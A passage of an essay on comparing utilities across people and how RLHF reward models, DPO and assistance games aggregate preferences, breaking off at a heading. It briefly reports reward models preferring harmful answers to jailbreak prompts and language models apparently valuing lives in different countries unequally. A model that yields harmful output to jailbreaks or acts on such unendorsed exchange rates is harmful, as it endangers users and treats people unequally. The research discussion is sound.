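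Suppose Ana would wait 30 minutes to avoid a day of the replacement bus, and Ben would wait 60 minutes to avoid a noisy night. If a minute of waiting is equally bad for both, Ben has twice as much at stake. Time is a better measure than money here, because a rich person may have thousands of times as much money as a poor one, but not thousands of times as many hours. But equal hours needn't have equal value. If Ana has two jobs and a small child, and Ben is retired and likes to read while he waits, a minute of waiting might be three times as bad for her as for him. Her 30 minutes would then be equivalent to 90 of his, and she would have more at stake than he does.

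Russell also suggests measuring dopamine or the electrical activity of neurons connected with pleasure and pain. If Alice and Bob smile and smack their lips at a lollipop in the same way, and have the same chemical and neural responses, he thinks it would be odd to insist that their enjoyment differs by a factor of a thousand or a million.

That is hard to dispute. We believe other people feel pain because they are built like us and react as we do. It would be strange to trust this reasoning about whether they feel pain but not at all about how much. The argument also falls outside Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, which covers what a person does in every situation but not what happens inside her while she does it. But the argument is strongest when two people's responses are nearly identical. If Ben's neurons fire 40% more than Ana's, he might feel 40% more, or his brain might use more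 neurons to produce the same feeling. Similar brains are good evidence against a factor of a thousand, but the railway's decision depends on whether the factor is above 1.5.

It also matters which activity the scanner measures. Earlier in his book, Russell describes experiments in which rats could press a lever to stimulate the reward system in their own brains. They kept pressing it, without stopping to eat or drink, until they collapsed. If we measured a rat's interests by the activity of its reward system, we might conclude that it had more at stake in the next press than in its next meal.

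### Intensity from response times

People usually answer quickly when one option is much better than the other and slowly when the two are almost equally good. Response times might therefore show intensity of preference directly, and they take almost no effort to record. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, use response times to estimate a population's average utility from choices between pairs of options. They present this as a way around Arrow's theorem. They cite d'Aspremont and Gevers for the point that utilities must be comparable to be summed, and propose using response times to measure intensity.

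They use the drift-diffusion model, a standard account of quick decisions in psychology. A person's leaning starts at zero and drifts towards the better option at a speed v, which the model takes to be the utility gap. Random noise pushes the leaning back and forth on the way. When it gets a distance b from zero in either direction, she makes the corresponding choice. A cautious person has a large b, called her boundary. The model gives

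P(she picks the better option) = 1 / [1 + exp(−2bv)]

This is the noisy-choice formula with beta equal to 2b. As before, choices alone determine only a product, here b times v. The average response time is (b/v) × (P − Q), where P is the chance of picking the better option and Q is the chance of picking the worse one. Response time depends on b and v differently than choices do, so using both can separate b from v. The table shows three people who all pick the better option 95% of the time.

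| Person | Boundary | Utility gap | Noise | Picks the better option | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 1.47 | 1 | 95% | 0.61 |
| Ben, if he is cautious | 2 | 0.74 | 1 | 95% | 2.45 |
| Ben, if his thinking is noisier | 2 | 2.94 | 2 | 95% | 0.61 |

A program given only choices would treat all three alike. Adding response times is a real improvement, because the program can then infer that the cautious Ben, who takes four times as long as Ana, cares half as much.

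To estimate Ana's boundary and Ben's separately, the program would need many answers from each. Preference data are often anonymous, with few answers per person, so Echenique and colleagues assume that everyone has the same boundary. They acknowledge that this is "tantamount to assuming a common temperature", which means giving everyone the same beta. The comparability that the sum requires is therefore partly assumed. The program can use response times to estimate the size of the shared boundary, but not to check whether people share one.

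Echenique and colleagues prove that if people's boundaries differ, their method's estimate settles on the lowest boundary in the population. The method gives the fastest answers more and more weight as the data grow, because drift has little effect in a very short time and those answers depend mostly on how far the leaning has to travel. It turns each answer into a score, whose sign comes from the choice and whose size comes from the speed, and averages the scores. But if some people are hastier than others, the fastest answers come mostly from them. Echenique and colleagues say that such differences are "not harmless". The program would score the cautious Ben's answers as if he were as hasty as the hastiest person in the data.

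They suggest estimating a separate boundary for each observable group, such as people who did the same task or used the same interface. A program that could follow individuals might learn Ben's own boundary. This would relax the assumption of a shared beta, but it wouldn't solve the problem in the last row of the table. If Ben's noise, boundary and utility gap are all twice Ana's, he chooses exactly as she does and takes exactly as long. The model sets everyone's noise to 1, so it would estimate his utility gap at half its real size. This is again Jevons's case of a like ratio in all directions, and a longer record of answers and times wouldn't reveal the difference.

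Speed may also depend on things unrelated to preference. Ben might read slowly, for example. Echenique and colleagues show that even a fixed pause for reading makes their basic estimate of the boundary grow without limit. They correct for a pause that is the same for everybody but don't address pauses that differ between people, which they leave for later work.

Their test on real data used nearly 14,000 decisions by 98 people, each a choice between a smaller payment that day and a larger one up to a year later. With response times, their estimate of the average preference matched the target with a similarity of about 0.998, where 1 is a perfect match, while the estimate from choices alone levelled off at about 0.993 or 0.994. But the target was an average of Bradley–Terry models, which they had fitted separately to each participant. These models give larger numbers to people who choose more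 steadily, so those people have more influence on the average. The similarity measure also ignores overall size. The test is therefore evidence that response times help to recover this average, but it could not show that the participants' units were equal.

### Evidence that should change minds

Jevons's proviso suggests a problem for the pessimist. Suppose researchers compared Ana's stake with Ben's by waiting time, response speed, tolerance of pain and brain activity, and Ben's came out between 1.2 and 1.4 times hers on every measure. All the methods could still be wrong, but only if some difference between the two people affected every measure by about the same proportion. The pessimist would have to explain why we should believe there is such a difference when nothing the researchers measured was evidence of it.

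There may be a way to look for the difference that Jevons thought nobody could discover. Some people say that a medicine has dulled all their feelings, good and bad. They can compare their feelings before and after from memory, which nobody can do between two minds. If some measure of brain activity fell whenever people reported that everything mattered less to them, while their choices stayed the same, researchers would have reason to think the measure tracked the intensity of feeling. They could then use it to compare Ana with Ben. People's memories might be unreliable, and the measure might not work the same way in every brain, but these are ordinary scientific doubts that further experiments could address.

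Anyone who thinks behaviour reveals a common scale should worry if different measures disagree. If Ben has twice as much at stake as Ana when measured in minutes, but half as much when measured in pinpricks, then minutes and pinpricks can't both be a common currency. Response times need a similar check. If coffee made Ben answer faster and raised his estimated dislike of noise by half, even though he found the noise no worse, the method would be measuring how awake he was.

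None of this evidence would persuade someone who agrees with Arrow that comparisons between people have no meaning, because on that view there is no fact for it to support. But anyone who holds that view must also deny that the Romans lost more than Nero gained.

For the railway, whether we can tell which schedule has the higher sum depends on how narrowly the evidence could limit the size of Ben's unit relative to Ana's. If his unit were between 0.8 and 1.3 times hers, his loss would be at most 5.2 of her units against her gain of 6, and night repair would have the higher sum anywhere in that range. If the range were 0.5 to 2, his loss could be anything from 2 to 8 of her units, and either schedule could have the higher sum.

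## What weights do present preference-learning methods apply?

Developers who train language models rarely ask how one person's unit of utility compares with another's. They usually collect comparisons from many people, ignore who made which, and fit one reward model to all of them. That model scores every answer, including those people disagree about, so fitting it weighs those people's preferences against each other.

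Suppose 100 people compare two answers, P and Q, and we know their utilities on a common scale. Sixty people prefer P, which is worth 1 unit more to each of them, and forty prefer Q, which is worth 10 units more to each of them. Q has the higher total utility, because choosing it over P gives the forty 400 more units and the sixty only 60 fewer.

If everybody always picks the answer she prefers, P wins 60% of the comparisons. The Bradley–Terry model then gives P the higher reward, by ln(60/40), or about 0.4, and training pushes the language model towards P. But suppose people choose by the Bradley–Terry formula themselves, with beta set to 1. P's supporters now make many mistakes, because they have little at stake. They pick P 73% of the time, while Q's supporters almost never do. P's share of the wins is

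0.6 × 0.731 + 0.4 × 0.00005 = 0.44

and Q gets the higher reward. The people and their stakes are the same in both cases, and only the noise in their choices has changed.

| How people choose | P's share of wins | Higher reward | Weight on a Q supporter's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without error | 60% | P | 0.10 |
| beta = 2 | 53% | P | 0.13 |
| beta = 1 | 44% | Q | 0.22 |
| beta = 0.1 | 42% | Q | 0.93 |

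The last column shows the implied welfare weight on a Q supporter if a P supporter has a weight of 1. When beta is 1, a P supporter picks P 73% of the time and Q 27%, so on average she adds 0.46 to P's lead. A Q supporter adds almost exactly 1 to Q's lead. The Q supporter's 10 units therefore count for about 2.2 times as much as the P supporter's single unit, so each of her units has a weight of about 0.22. Raising her stake from 10 to 1,000 would add almost nothing to Q's lead, because she already picks Q nearly every time.

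The weights get closer to equal as people choose more randomly, because even people with a lot at stake then make some mistakes, and the rate of mistakes reflects the size of the stake. But this holds only if everyone is equally error-prone for the same stake, which can't be inferred from their choices alone.

### Pooled rewards follow the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a person's choice but is missing from the data, such as who that person is. They proved that when there is hidden context and there are more than two answers, a reward model fitted to the pooled comparisons ranks the answers by their Borda count. An answer's Borda score here is the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative. This gives the same ranking as awarding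 points for places on a ballot.

Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. Training adjusts the reward of each answer y until no small change would improve the fit. At that point the model's average predicted win rate for y must equal its actual one, because otherwise a slightly higher or lower reward would fit better:

Borda score of y = average over alternatives z of exp(r(y)) / [exp(r(y)) + exp(r(z))]

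The right-hand side uses the same alternatives for every answer, so it depends only on r(y) and rises with it. An answer with a higher Borda score must therefore have a higher reward. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo and note that Bradley and Terry rediscovered it.

The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a model that can assign any reward to each answer. Real reward models have to generalise to answers that people never compared, so they may depart from the Borda count.

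The theorem implies that a reward model fitted to all the pairwise comparisons in the 23 ballots from the earlier comparison of voting rules would rank C first, as the Borda count did. Instant runoff elects A from the same ballots, and ranked pairs elects B. A developer who fits a reward model in the usual way has therefore chosen the Borda count over these other rules, probably without knowing it.

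Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the Borda count gives the same ranking as average utility if people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer, apart from some unusual distributions. This condition is plausible when annotators make random slips about which of two summaries is clearer, but much less plausible when one answer divides them and another doesn't.

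The Borda count can choose the wrong answer even when majority vote and average utility favor the same one. Suppose 60% of people value answers R, S and T at 10, 1 and 0, and the other 40% value them at 0, 1 and 0.5. R has the highest average utility, at 6, and 60% of people prefer it to each of the others. But everyone prefers S to T and 40% prefer S to R, so S wins 70% of its comparisons overall, R wins 60%, and the pooled reward ranks S first.

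S leads because of T, which nobody likes best. R comes first if T makes up less than a fifth of the answers that annotators see, and S comes first if T makes up more. Halpern and colleagues point out that language models tend to produce many near-copies of the same answer. If the model that supplies the answers produces many paraphrases of T, S will get the higher reward even though nobody's preferences have changed.

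A routine step in preparing the data can also change the rule. Many developers ask several annotators about each pair and keep only the majority's choice. This may remove noise, but it also removes the difference between a 60% win and a unanimous one. According to Halpern and colleagues, fitting a reward to these majority labels gives the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head contests they win. R wins both of its contests, so it would come first under this rule.

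### What the pooled reward did in experiments

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested their theorem on simulated options numbered from 0 to 1. Everyone valued an option below 0.8 at its own number. Above 0.8, half the people valued an option at twice its number and the other half at nothing, so average utility equalled the option's number across the whole range. But an option at 0.79 won about 89% of its comparisons, while one at 0.9 won only half because half the people considered it worthless. The learned reward closely followed these win rates instead of average utility.

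They also studied a public dataset in which some annotators were told to pick the more helpful of two chatbot answers and others the less harmful one. The hidden context here was the annotator's instruction, which the reward model couldn't see. They tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts that trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A reward model trained only on the helpfulness data preferred the harmful answer to the safe one for 52.4% of these prompts. One trained only on the harmlessness data did so for 3.7%, but it was no better than chance at telling which answers to ordinary prompts were helpful. The model trained on both datasets preferred the harmful answer for 25.1% of the jailbreaks.

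To address this, the researchers learn a range of possible scores for each answer, so that a wide range reveals disagreement. One version of their model ranked the harmful answer higher 32.1% of the time when they used average scores. When they instead judged each answer by the bottom 1% of its range, this fell to 13.4%, with no loss of accuracy on helpfulness. This is a sensible precaution against jailbreaks, but it gives a lot of weight to whoever likes an answer least, and the researchers chose that rule themselves.

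The same precaution might not help in the example Siththaranjan and colleagues use to introduce the problem, a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, an American aid programme for poorer students. Training on everyone's comparisons teaches the chatbot to mention the grants less. This is slightly more convenient for most users, but some poorer students may never learn how they could afford college. Mentioning the grants would probably produce a higher sum of utilities. They also warn of the opposite danger, a system that follows whoever has the most extreme preferences.

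### What anonymous comparisons leave out

A developer can't always identify the answer with the highest average utility from anonymous comparisons, however many she collects. In the first example, 60 people preferred P by 1 unit, 40 preferred Q by 10, and P won 44% of the comparisons when beta was 1. If 30 people instead preferred P by 10 units and 70 preferred Q by about 1.4, P would again win 44%. The two datasets would look the same, but Q has the higher average utility in the first group and P has the higher average in the second.

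Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no fixed procedure can always recover the ranking by average utility from such data. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) extended this result to any continuous model of noisy choice with at least two options and two types of people. The paper also showed that direct preference optimisation (DPO) follows the Borda count as well. DPO is a popular method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

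They give several examples of how fragile the resulting ranking is. In one, raising one answer's share of the samples from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two. In another, a third of people love long summaries, a third love short ones, and the rest slightly prefer medium ones. Medium summaries have the lowest average utility, but they win just over half of their comparisons, so they come first in the pooled ranking.

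To test whether this happens with real opinions, Shirali and colleagues took 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys and estimated how strongly different political groups favoured each reply. The Borda ranking was stable for most questions, but for 306 of them it could change depending on how often each reply came up for comparison. In 136 of those, the top reply changed. About half of the reversals required shifting less than 23% of the sampling from some replies to others.

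The impossibility results apply only if the data don't show who made each choice. If annotators of every type judge every pair, Shirali and colleagues have a method that does recover the average. Surprisingly, it uses only the pairs on which everyone agrees. In the original railway example, night repair is worth 6 more to Ana and 4 less to Ben. With beta set to 1, the odds that a unanimous verdict favours night repair are

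exp(6) × exp(−4) = exp(2), or about 7.4 to 1

so the odds reveal the sum of their gains and losses. They agree only when one of them makes a mistake, and Ben makes more mistakes because he has less at stake. This happens on about 2% of occasions, so the method throws away the other 98% of the data. Shirali and colleagues proved that with more than three types of people, any method of this direct kind has to discard the disagreements if it is to recover the average.

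The test used a language model and three simulated types of people, who preferred long, short and medium-length text respectively. The learned reward agreed with the true average in 93.9% of test cases, compared with 89.6% for ordinary pooling.

But the method still depends on everyone having the same beta. If Ben chooses twice as steadily as Ana, the odds become exp(6 − 8), which favours day repair by 7.4 to 1. Even if a developer knows who made each choice, she has to assume a common scale before she can add up people's utilities, because she can't infer one from the choices.

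Shirali and colleagues also found that, under mild conditions, weighted sums are the only rules for combining people's rewards that give the same ranking for every set of rewards that fits the data. The minimum and the Nash rule fail because adding a constant to one person's rewards doesn't affect her choices but can change the ranking. Shirali and colleagues favour equal weights because unequal ones need a strong justification, but they accept that this is a social question and that a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people more weight.

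### How much average utility can be lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measured how far a method can fall short of the highest achievable average utility. They define its distortion as that highest average divided by the average utility of what the method chooses, in the worst case. A distortion of 2 means that people might get half the average utility they could have had. They assume that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1 on a common scale, that everyone chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula with the same beta, and that the number of comparisons is unlimited.

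If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

D = (beta / 2) × (1 + exp(−beta)) / (1 − exp(−beta))

when there are many options. Gölz and colleagues prove this with a population whose choices look like coin tosses. Take beta = 5, and suppose 4.8% of people value one special option at 1 and everything else at 0. The rest value the special option at 0 and everything else at 0.02. The few supporters of the special option choose it almost every time, and the many opponents barely care, so every option wins half of its comparisons. Nothing in the data marks out the special option, but its average utility is 0.048, against 0.019 for any other. A method that has to guess will probably lose a factor of 2.5.

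| beta | How often someone picks an option worth 1 over one worth 0 | Smallest distortion any method can guarantee (D) | Upper limit for the Borda count (D squared) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.0 | 25 |

When people's choices are very noisy, pooling them loses almost nothing. As people become more consistent, their choices carry less information about how strongly they prefer one option, and the possible loss grows. Gölz and colleagues show that for large values of beta, the Borda count's worst case is at least about beta, roughly twice the smallest worst case possible.

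An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback achieves the smallest possible distortion. It looks for a mixture of answers that wins at least half of its comparisons against any other mixture. For the 23 voters, that mixture gives A 27% of the time, B 64%, and C, which the Borda count puts first, only 9%.

Developers also limit how far training can move a language model from its starting behaviour. Nash learning keeps the same guarantee under such a limit, but the worst case for RLHF then grows exponentially with beta. For example, suppose beta is 10 and all but one person in 5,000 value answer c at 1, a at 0.1 and b at 0. The remaining person values b at 1 and the others at 0. If c turns up tens of thousands of times as often as a or b in the comparisons, b wins about 2.5 in 10,000 of its comparisons and a about 2.2 in 10,000 of its own, so b gets the higher reward. If the starting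 model almost never gives answer c and can't move far, training will steer it from a to b, although a has 500 times b's average utility.

This example depends on a very strange set of comparisons, so it doesn't show that deployed chatbots are hundreds of times worse than they could be. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when the compared answers come from the starting model itself, which is closer to common practice. Their bounds show how much utility the usual method could lose, but someone would have to measure real people's utilities to find out how much it normally loses.

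They add that the same problem affects Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to users' votes. In the worst case, the top-ranked model could be much less useful to the average user than a lower-ranked one.

### Writing in a different rule

Researchers have proposed several ways to treat minorities better. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) suggests training the language model to maximise the reward of whichever group is worst off. The method first sorts annotators into groups by assigning each person to the reward model that best predicts her choices, refitting each model to the people assigned to it, and repeating until the groups stop changing.

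In one experiment, GPT-4 simulated annotators with two conflicting sets of tastes. When the groups were the same size, a single reward model predicted one group's choices 67% of the time and the other's 70%. When one group was ten times as large, the figures were 72% for the majority and 42% for the minority, which is worse than random guessing.

They then had GPT-4 compare trained language models with the original by each group's standards. The max-min model won 57.5% of the time by one group's standards and 60% by the other's. A model trained with a single reward on the ten-to-one data won 55% and 45%. Because the max-min model learned from equal groups, a fairer comparison is with a single-reward model also trained on equal groups, which won 56% and 52%. The max-min model still did better, though on only 50 test prompts.

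As the railway example showed, a rule that favours the worst off needs a common zero, which comparisons don't supply. In the P and Q example, if each group values the answer it doesn't want at 0, the rule mixes the two answers and gives Q one time in eleven. Adding 10 to all of one group's rewards would make the rule give the other group's favourite every time. The rule is a reasonable way to protect people who would otherwise do badly, but someone has to decide what counts as doing badly.

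*Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) lets the developer choose the voting rule by choosing the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small. It introduces two new losses. One imitates the Copeland rule. A huge win counts for little more than a clear one, so the result depends mainly on which option wins each contest. The other imitates the Kemeny rule, which looks for the ranking that contradicts the fewest comparisons.

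For the 23 voters, Copeland gives a three-way tie, because each option wins one contest and loses one. Kemeny ranks them B, C, A, which contradicts 30 of the 69 pairwise preferences, fewer than any other order. An and colleagues list the standard conditions that each rule meets. For instance, Copeland and Kemeny always choose an option that beats every other by a majority, if there is one, while the usual loss might not. Their proof for the Copeland loss covers one pair at a time, so it gives less assurance about what a large model will do with thousands of answers. Their work makes the choice of rule explicit, which is an improvement. But the developer still can't determine from the comparisons whether to prefer Copeland or Kemeny, and neither rule takes into account how much anyone has at stake.

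A third proposal is to train a separate reward model for each group of raters. In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) simulated 60 raters, who preferred concise, detailed or technical answers and made 971 comparisons. Their program found three groups in the data. Overall accuracy rose from 46.9% with one reward model to 67.9% with three. The gap between the best- and worst-served groups fell from 15.9 percentage points to 9.6.

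These results show, unsurprisingly, that one reward can't fit three conflicting tastes. Gopinadh and colleagues present them as evidence that majorities dominate pooled training, and they call one group the majority. But each group had 20 raters, so size can't explain why that group did better at first. The single model was also slightly worse than guessing, so it was easy to beat.

Separate rewards make sense for a chatbot that can be brief with one user and detailed with another. But like separate policies for groups with different values, they don't produce a single railway schedule. The program would have learned each group's tastes from data, but the railway would have to choose the rule for combining them, just as Chakraborty and colleagues chose the minimum and An and colleagues chose the voting rules.

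### The exchange rates in a trained model

We could also ask a language model to make trade-offs between people and infer the weights from its answers. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues fitted utilities to language models' choices between outcomes. They concluded that the models have coherent values that go beyond repeating biases in their training data. They also estimated exchange rates, such as how many lives in one country a model treats as equal to one life in another.

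An exchange rate of this kind depends on both how strongly the model favours one country and how much its choices respond to the number of people saved. Suppose a model has to choose between saving people in country X and saving the same number in country Y, and it picks X 60% of the time. Suppose also that the fitted utility grows with the logarithm of the number of people saved. If the model picks the larger of two groups from the same country 67% of the time when one is twice the size, then one life in X is worth 1.5 in Y. If it picks the larger group only 53.5% of the time, the same 60% preference for X implies that one life in X is worth more than 7 in Y. The second model may not favour X any more strongly than the first, because the higher exchange rate may only reflect that its choices respond less to numbers.

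Forcing a choice adds to the problem, as it did in the Moral Machine survey. A language model that can't answer "treat them equally" must pick someone, and the order of the options or a detail of the wording may determine its choice. A small bias of this sort would look like a view about whose lives are worth more.

The exchange rates would be more convincing if they stayed about the same when researchers reordered the options, reworded the question and let the model refuse to rank the two groups. Stable rates would be a serious warning about how the model might act when it has to allocate help. They would also be weights that no one had voted for or defended. But the railway couldn't learn from them how much Ben should count, just as it couldn't learn that from Carla's old schedules.

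### Whether annotations record preferences at all

All of these methods assume that an annotator who picks an answer prefers it. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that this is often false for questions about values, drawing on decades of survey research. In a 1964 study, Philip Converse found that on several political issues, people who were asked the same question months apart gave almost random replies. Many of them seemed to have no opinion and to have made one up out of politeness.

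Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish this from two other problems. People may form a preference on the spot, based on whatever the question brings to mind. They may also interpret the question differently. One annotator might take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean comforting. Both could be perfectly consistent in their answers, and a developer would mistake their different readings of the word for different preferences.

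The researchers accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. They looked for unstable preferences in two datasets that include contested questions. When they removed the least consistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. If the inconsistency were only random noise, removing those annotators should have made the averages more precise without moving them so far in one direction.

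Forced choices can also hide that someone is content with either answer. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to accept or reject each of three answers to a prompt separately. In one of their examples, some people might date Malaysia's independence to 1957, when Malaya became independent, and others to 1963, when Malaya joined other territories to form Malaysia. Three people judged the answers to each of 107 prompts, and for 85 prompts at least two answers won majority approval. A method that keeps only the most popular answer would discard the other approved answers.

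Participants accepted 65% of all the answers they saw. If each had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more answers with majority approval, close to the actual 79%. The count shows that people often find more than one answer acceptable when they are allowed to say so, but it doesn't show that they agreed on which answers were acceptable, although their written reasons sometimes suggest that they did.

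A forced choice gives a person who would be happy with either answer the same vote as someone who finds one of them intolerable. If Ana had no real preference between two schedules and Ben couldn't sleep under one of them, a survey that made both of them pick would give her arbitrary choice the same weight as his. Letting people answer "either is fine" would remove some of these arbitrary votes with almost no extra effort.

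Removing inconsistent annotators is riskier. It gives them a weight of zero, and the shift in the ratings suggests that they differ from the others in their opinions as well as their consistency. Some may have been clicking at random. Others may have found the question hard and changed their minds, and it isn't obvious that they should count for less than people who never hesitated. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest keeping such answers where they carry some information and giving them a suitable weight, which the developer would have to choose.

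## Do people's signals stay honest when the weights depend on them?

So far, people's choices may have been noisy or arbitrary, but nobody has tried to mislead the program. Ben could gain by doing so. In the original numbers, night repair leaves Ana 6 better off and Ben 4 worse off than day repair, so a program that maximises the sum picks night repair. If Ben can get the program to estimate his loss from the noise at 7, it will pick day repair. He ends up 4 better off, and the total falls from 12 to 10.

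If Ben exaggerates a loss of 4 into a loss of 7, the effect on the sum is the same as multiplying his welfare weight by 1.75. A program designed to count everyone equally therefore lets Ben set his own weight if it accepts reports without checking them.

A single principal in an assistance game has no reason to exaggerate, because she and the machine receive the same reward, so she gains by teaching it well. With two principals, the machine maximises some combination of their rewards while each person cares about her own, so Ana and Ben have the same reason to exaggerate. If both claim the largest stake the machine will accept, it learns which side each is on but not how much either cares.

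### Assistance games with several principals

Russell and Hadfield-Menell co-authored two papers on this problem in 2020. In the first, *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020), several people, each with a private reward function, demonstrate what they want by acting in a shared environment. A robot observes them and then acts to maximise a combination of their rewards. The designers give it the rule for combining them in advance, such as the sum or the minimum, so the robot has to infer only the individual rewards.

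Each person gets some reward from her own demonstration and some from what the robot does afterwards. Fickinger and colleagues call a method straightforward if each person has a strategy that is best for her whatever the others do. Under such a method, Ben can choose his demonstration without guessing what Ana will demonstrate.

They then apply the philosopher Allan Gibbard's 1973 theorem about voting. When demonstrations matter little compared with the robot's later behaviour, a demonstration is in effect a ballot, and the only straightforward methods that don't use chance are trivial ones, in which either one person decides among the possible outcomes or only two outcomes are possible. A second theorem, which Gibbard proved in 1978, shows that methods that use chance can be straightforward only if they amount to a lottery between methods limited to two outcomes and methods in which one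 person chooses from a menu.

If the railway will only ever consider night repair and day repair, the exception for two outcomes applies, and a majority vote gives nobody a reason to lie. But if the railway adds a third plan, people can again have a reason to lie.

### An attack on inverse reinforcement learning

Gibbard's theorems establish that in some situation a lie will benefit the person telling it, but they don't give a way to find that lie. Fickinger and colleagues looked for such lies under maximum-entropy IRL, a common method that picks the reward function under which the demonstrations are most probable. Their version pooled everyone's demonstrations and fitted one reward function to them.

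Under this method, the robot's behaviour matches the average of the demonstrations. Suppose Ben wants the robot to spend 10 steps on quiet squares of a map, and Ana's demonstration spends none there. If Ben honestly demonstrates 10, the robot will aim for 5, but if he demonstrates 20, it will aim for the 10 he wants.

In the experiment, two simulated people moved around a 5-by-6 grid for 40 steps. Every square had some amount of three features, and each person's reward was a weighted sum of them. The strategic person's weights were (0.9, 1, 0). She did best by demonstrating honestly when the other person's weights were (1, 0, 0), so that they both liked the first feature. When those weights were instead (0, 0, 1), so that the two liked none of the same features, the researchers' solver found a misleading path that served her better.

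In the successor paper, also called *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) showed that finding the best lie against this family of methods is a standard least-squares problem, which a computer can solve quickly. Some people had hoped that it would take too much computing. Fickinger and colleagues compare such lying to the behavior of some users of Tay, the Microsoft chatbot, who exaggerated because they knew that it was learning from them.

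### Making lies expensive

As a remedy, both papers propose learning from actions that have real consequences for the person who takes them. If Ben has to live with the results of his demonstration, exaggerating will have a downside for him.

Suppose the railway runs a trial before it schedules the repairs. On trial nights, crews work outside Ben's window, and he can stay at home or take a free hotel room across town. To test whether the noise harms Ben by more than 6, the value of night repair to Ana, the program picks a hotel that inconveniences him by 6. An honest Ben stays at home, because the noise harms him by only 4. If he goes to the hotel, the program will infer that he has more at stake than Ana and schedule the repairs by day.

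Let d be the length of the trial divided by the length of the repairs. Compared with having quiet nights throughout, Ben's losses are:

| What Ben does | Loss during the trial | Loss during the repairs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at home (honest) | 4d | 4 | 4d + 4 |
| Goes to the hotel (exaggerates) | 6d | 0 | 6d |

He exaggerates as long as 6d is less than 4d + 4, so he stops when d reaches 2. To plan 20 nights of work, the railway would need a 40-night trial. If his answer set the schedule for ten years, the trial would have to last twenty years.

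The test also assumes that the railway knows how large a burden the trip is for Ben, measured in Ana's units. Suppose he has a car and the burden is really 5. Exaggerating then adds a burden of only 1 for each unit of d, and he will keep exaggerating until d reaches 4. People who can easily put on a convincing demonstration can exaggerate more, whether or not they have more at stake.

Fickinger and colleagues call a mechanism "collegial" if people get enough of their reward from their own actions. In their general result, rewards lie between 0 and M, and g is the smallest difference in reward between anyone's best and second-best actions. If the weight d on the demonstration is greater than M/g, every method is straightforward, including ones that Gibbard's theorems would otherwise rule out. The reasoning is the same as in Ben's case. A person who lies loses at least d × g during the demonstration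 and can gain at most M afterwards.

This reasoning works when the robot takes a single action. The paper defines M as the limit on the reward from one step, but a lie that loses Ben one step's worth of reward might improve a hundred later steps. The condition would then have to be up to a hundred times stricter. In the successor's gridworld, the strategic person became honest only when her demonstration counted about 100 times as much as the robot's behaviour.

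Smaller personal consequences can still encourage honesty. Suppose three people vote among three options, the option with the most votes wins, and a tie is broken at random. Each person's utilities add up to 1. Ana values the options at 0.55, 0.40 and 0.05. One of the others votes for her second choice and the other votes for her third. If Ana votes honestly, the result is a three-way tie, worth 1/3 to her on average. If she votes for her second choice, it wins and she gets 0.40, so she does better by voting dishonestly. But if she also has to live with the option she votes for, for as long as she lives with the winner, an honest vote is worth 0.55 + 0.33 = 0.88 and a dishonest one 0.40 + 0.40 = 0.80. Fickinger and colleagues calculate that a third of all possible sets of utilities give a voter a reason to lie when only the winner affects her, but only a ninth do when she must also live with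 the option she votes for.

Past purchases can show how much people care about something without requiring them to spend more. Ben bought earplugs for years without knowing that anyone would use his receipts to plan repairs, so they are probably honest evidence. This method works only once, because after his neighbours hear that earplug sales affect the repair schedule, they can buy a $5 box just to influence it.

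### What an honest demonstration leaves out

The 2020 papers also study a simpler game based on the multi-armed bandit, a standard model of repeated choice among options with different payoffs. The robot can either choose an option itself or let a person choose. It sees what people choose but not how much they enjoy it.

In this version, more rounds of demonstration favour honesty. Suppose Ben's favourite option is worth 0.6 to him and the next best is worth 0.4, and the robot will act once after everyone has finished. If he has more than 0.6 / (0.1 × 0.2) = 30 rounds, always picking his favourite is better for him than any strategy in which he picks it less than 90% of the time.

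Fickinger and colleagues assume that every person's utilities add up to 1, which is one way to normalize them. The game therefore starts with a common scale, and the robot never has to infer one from what people do.

Even with that scale, honest demonstrations can fail to reveal the best option. In the successor paper's example, one person values three options at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and the other values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The middle option has the highest total, 0.8 against 0.6 for each of the others, but neither person picks it. Making demonstrations more costly doesn't help, because it gives people a stronger reason to stick to their favourites.

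The researchers propose rewarding people only for options they haven't chosen before, so that each person chooses in order of preference and reveals her full ranking. An option scores 1 for each first place, 1/2 for each second and 1/3 for each third, and the robot chooses at random, partly in proportion to the scores. In this example it would pick the middle option only about 30% of the time. The guarantee on total utility also weakens as options are added, slightly faster than the square root of their number.

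### Paying for the truth

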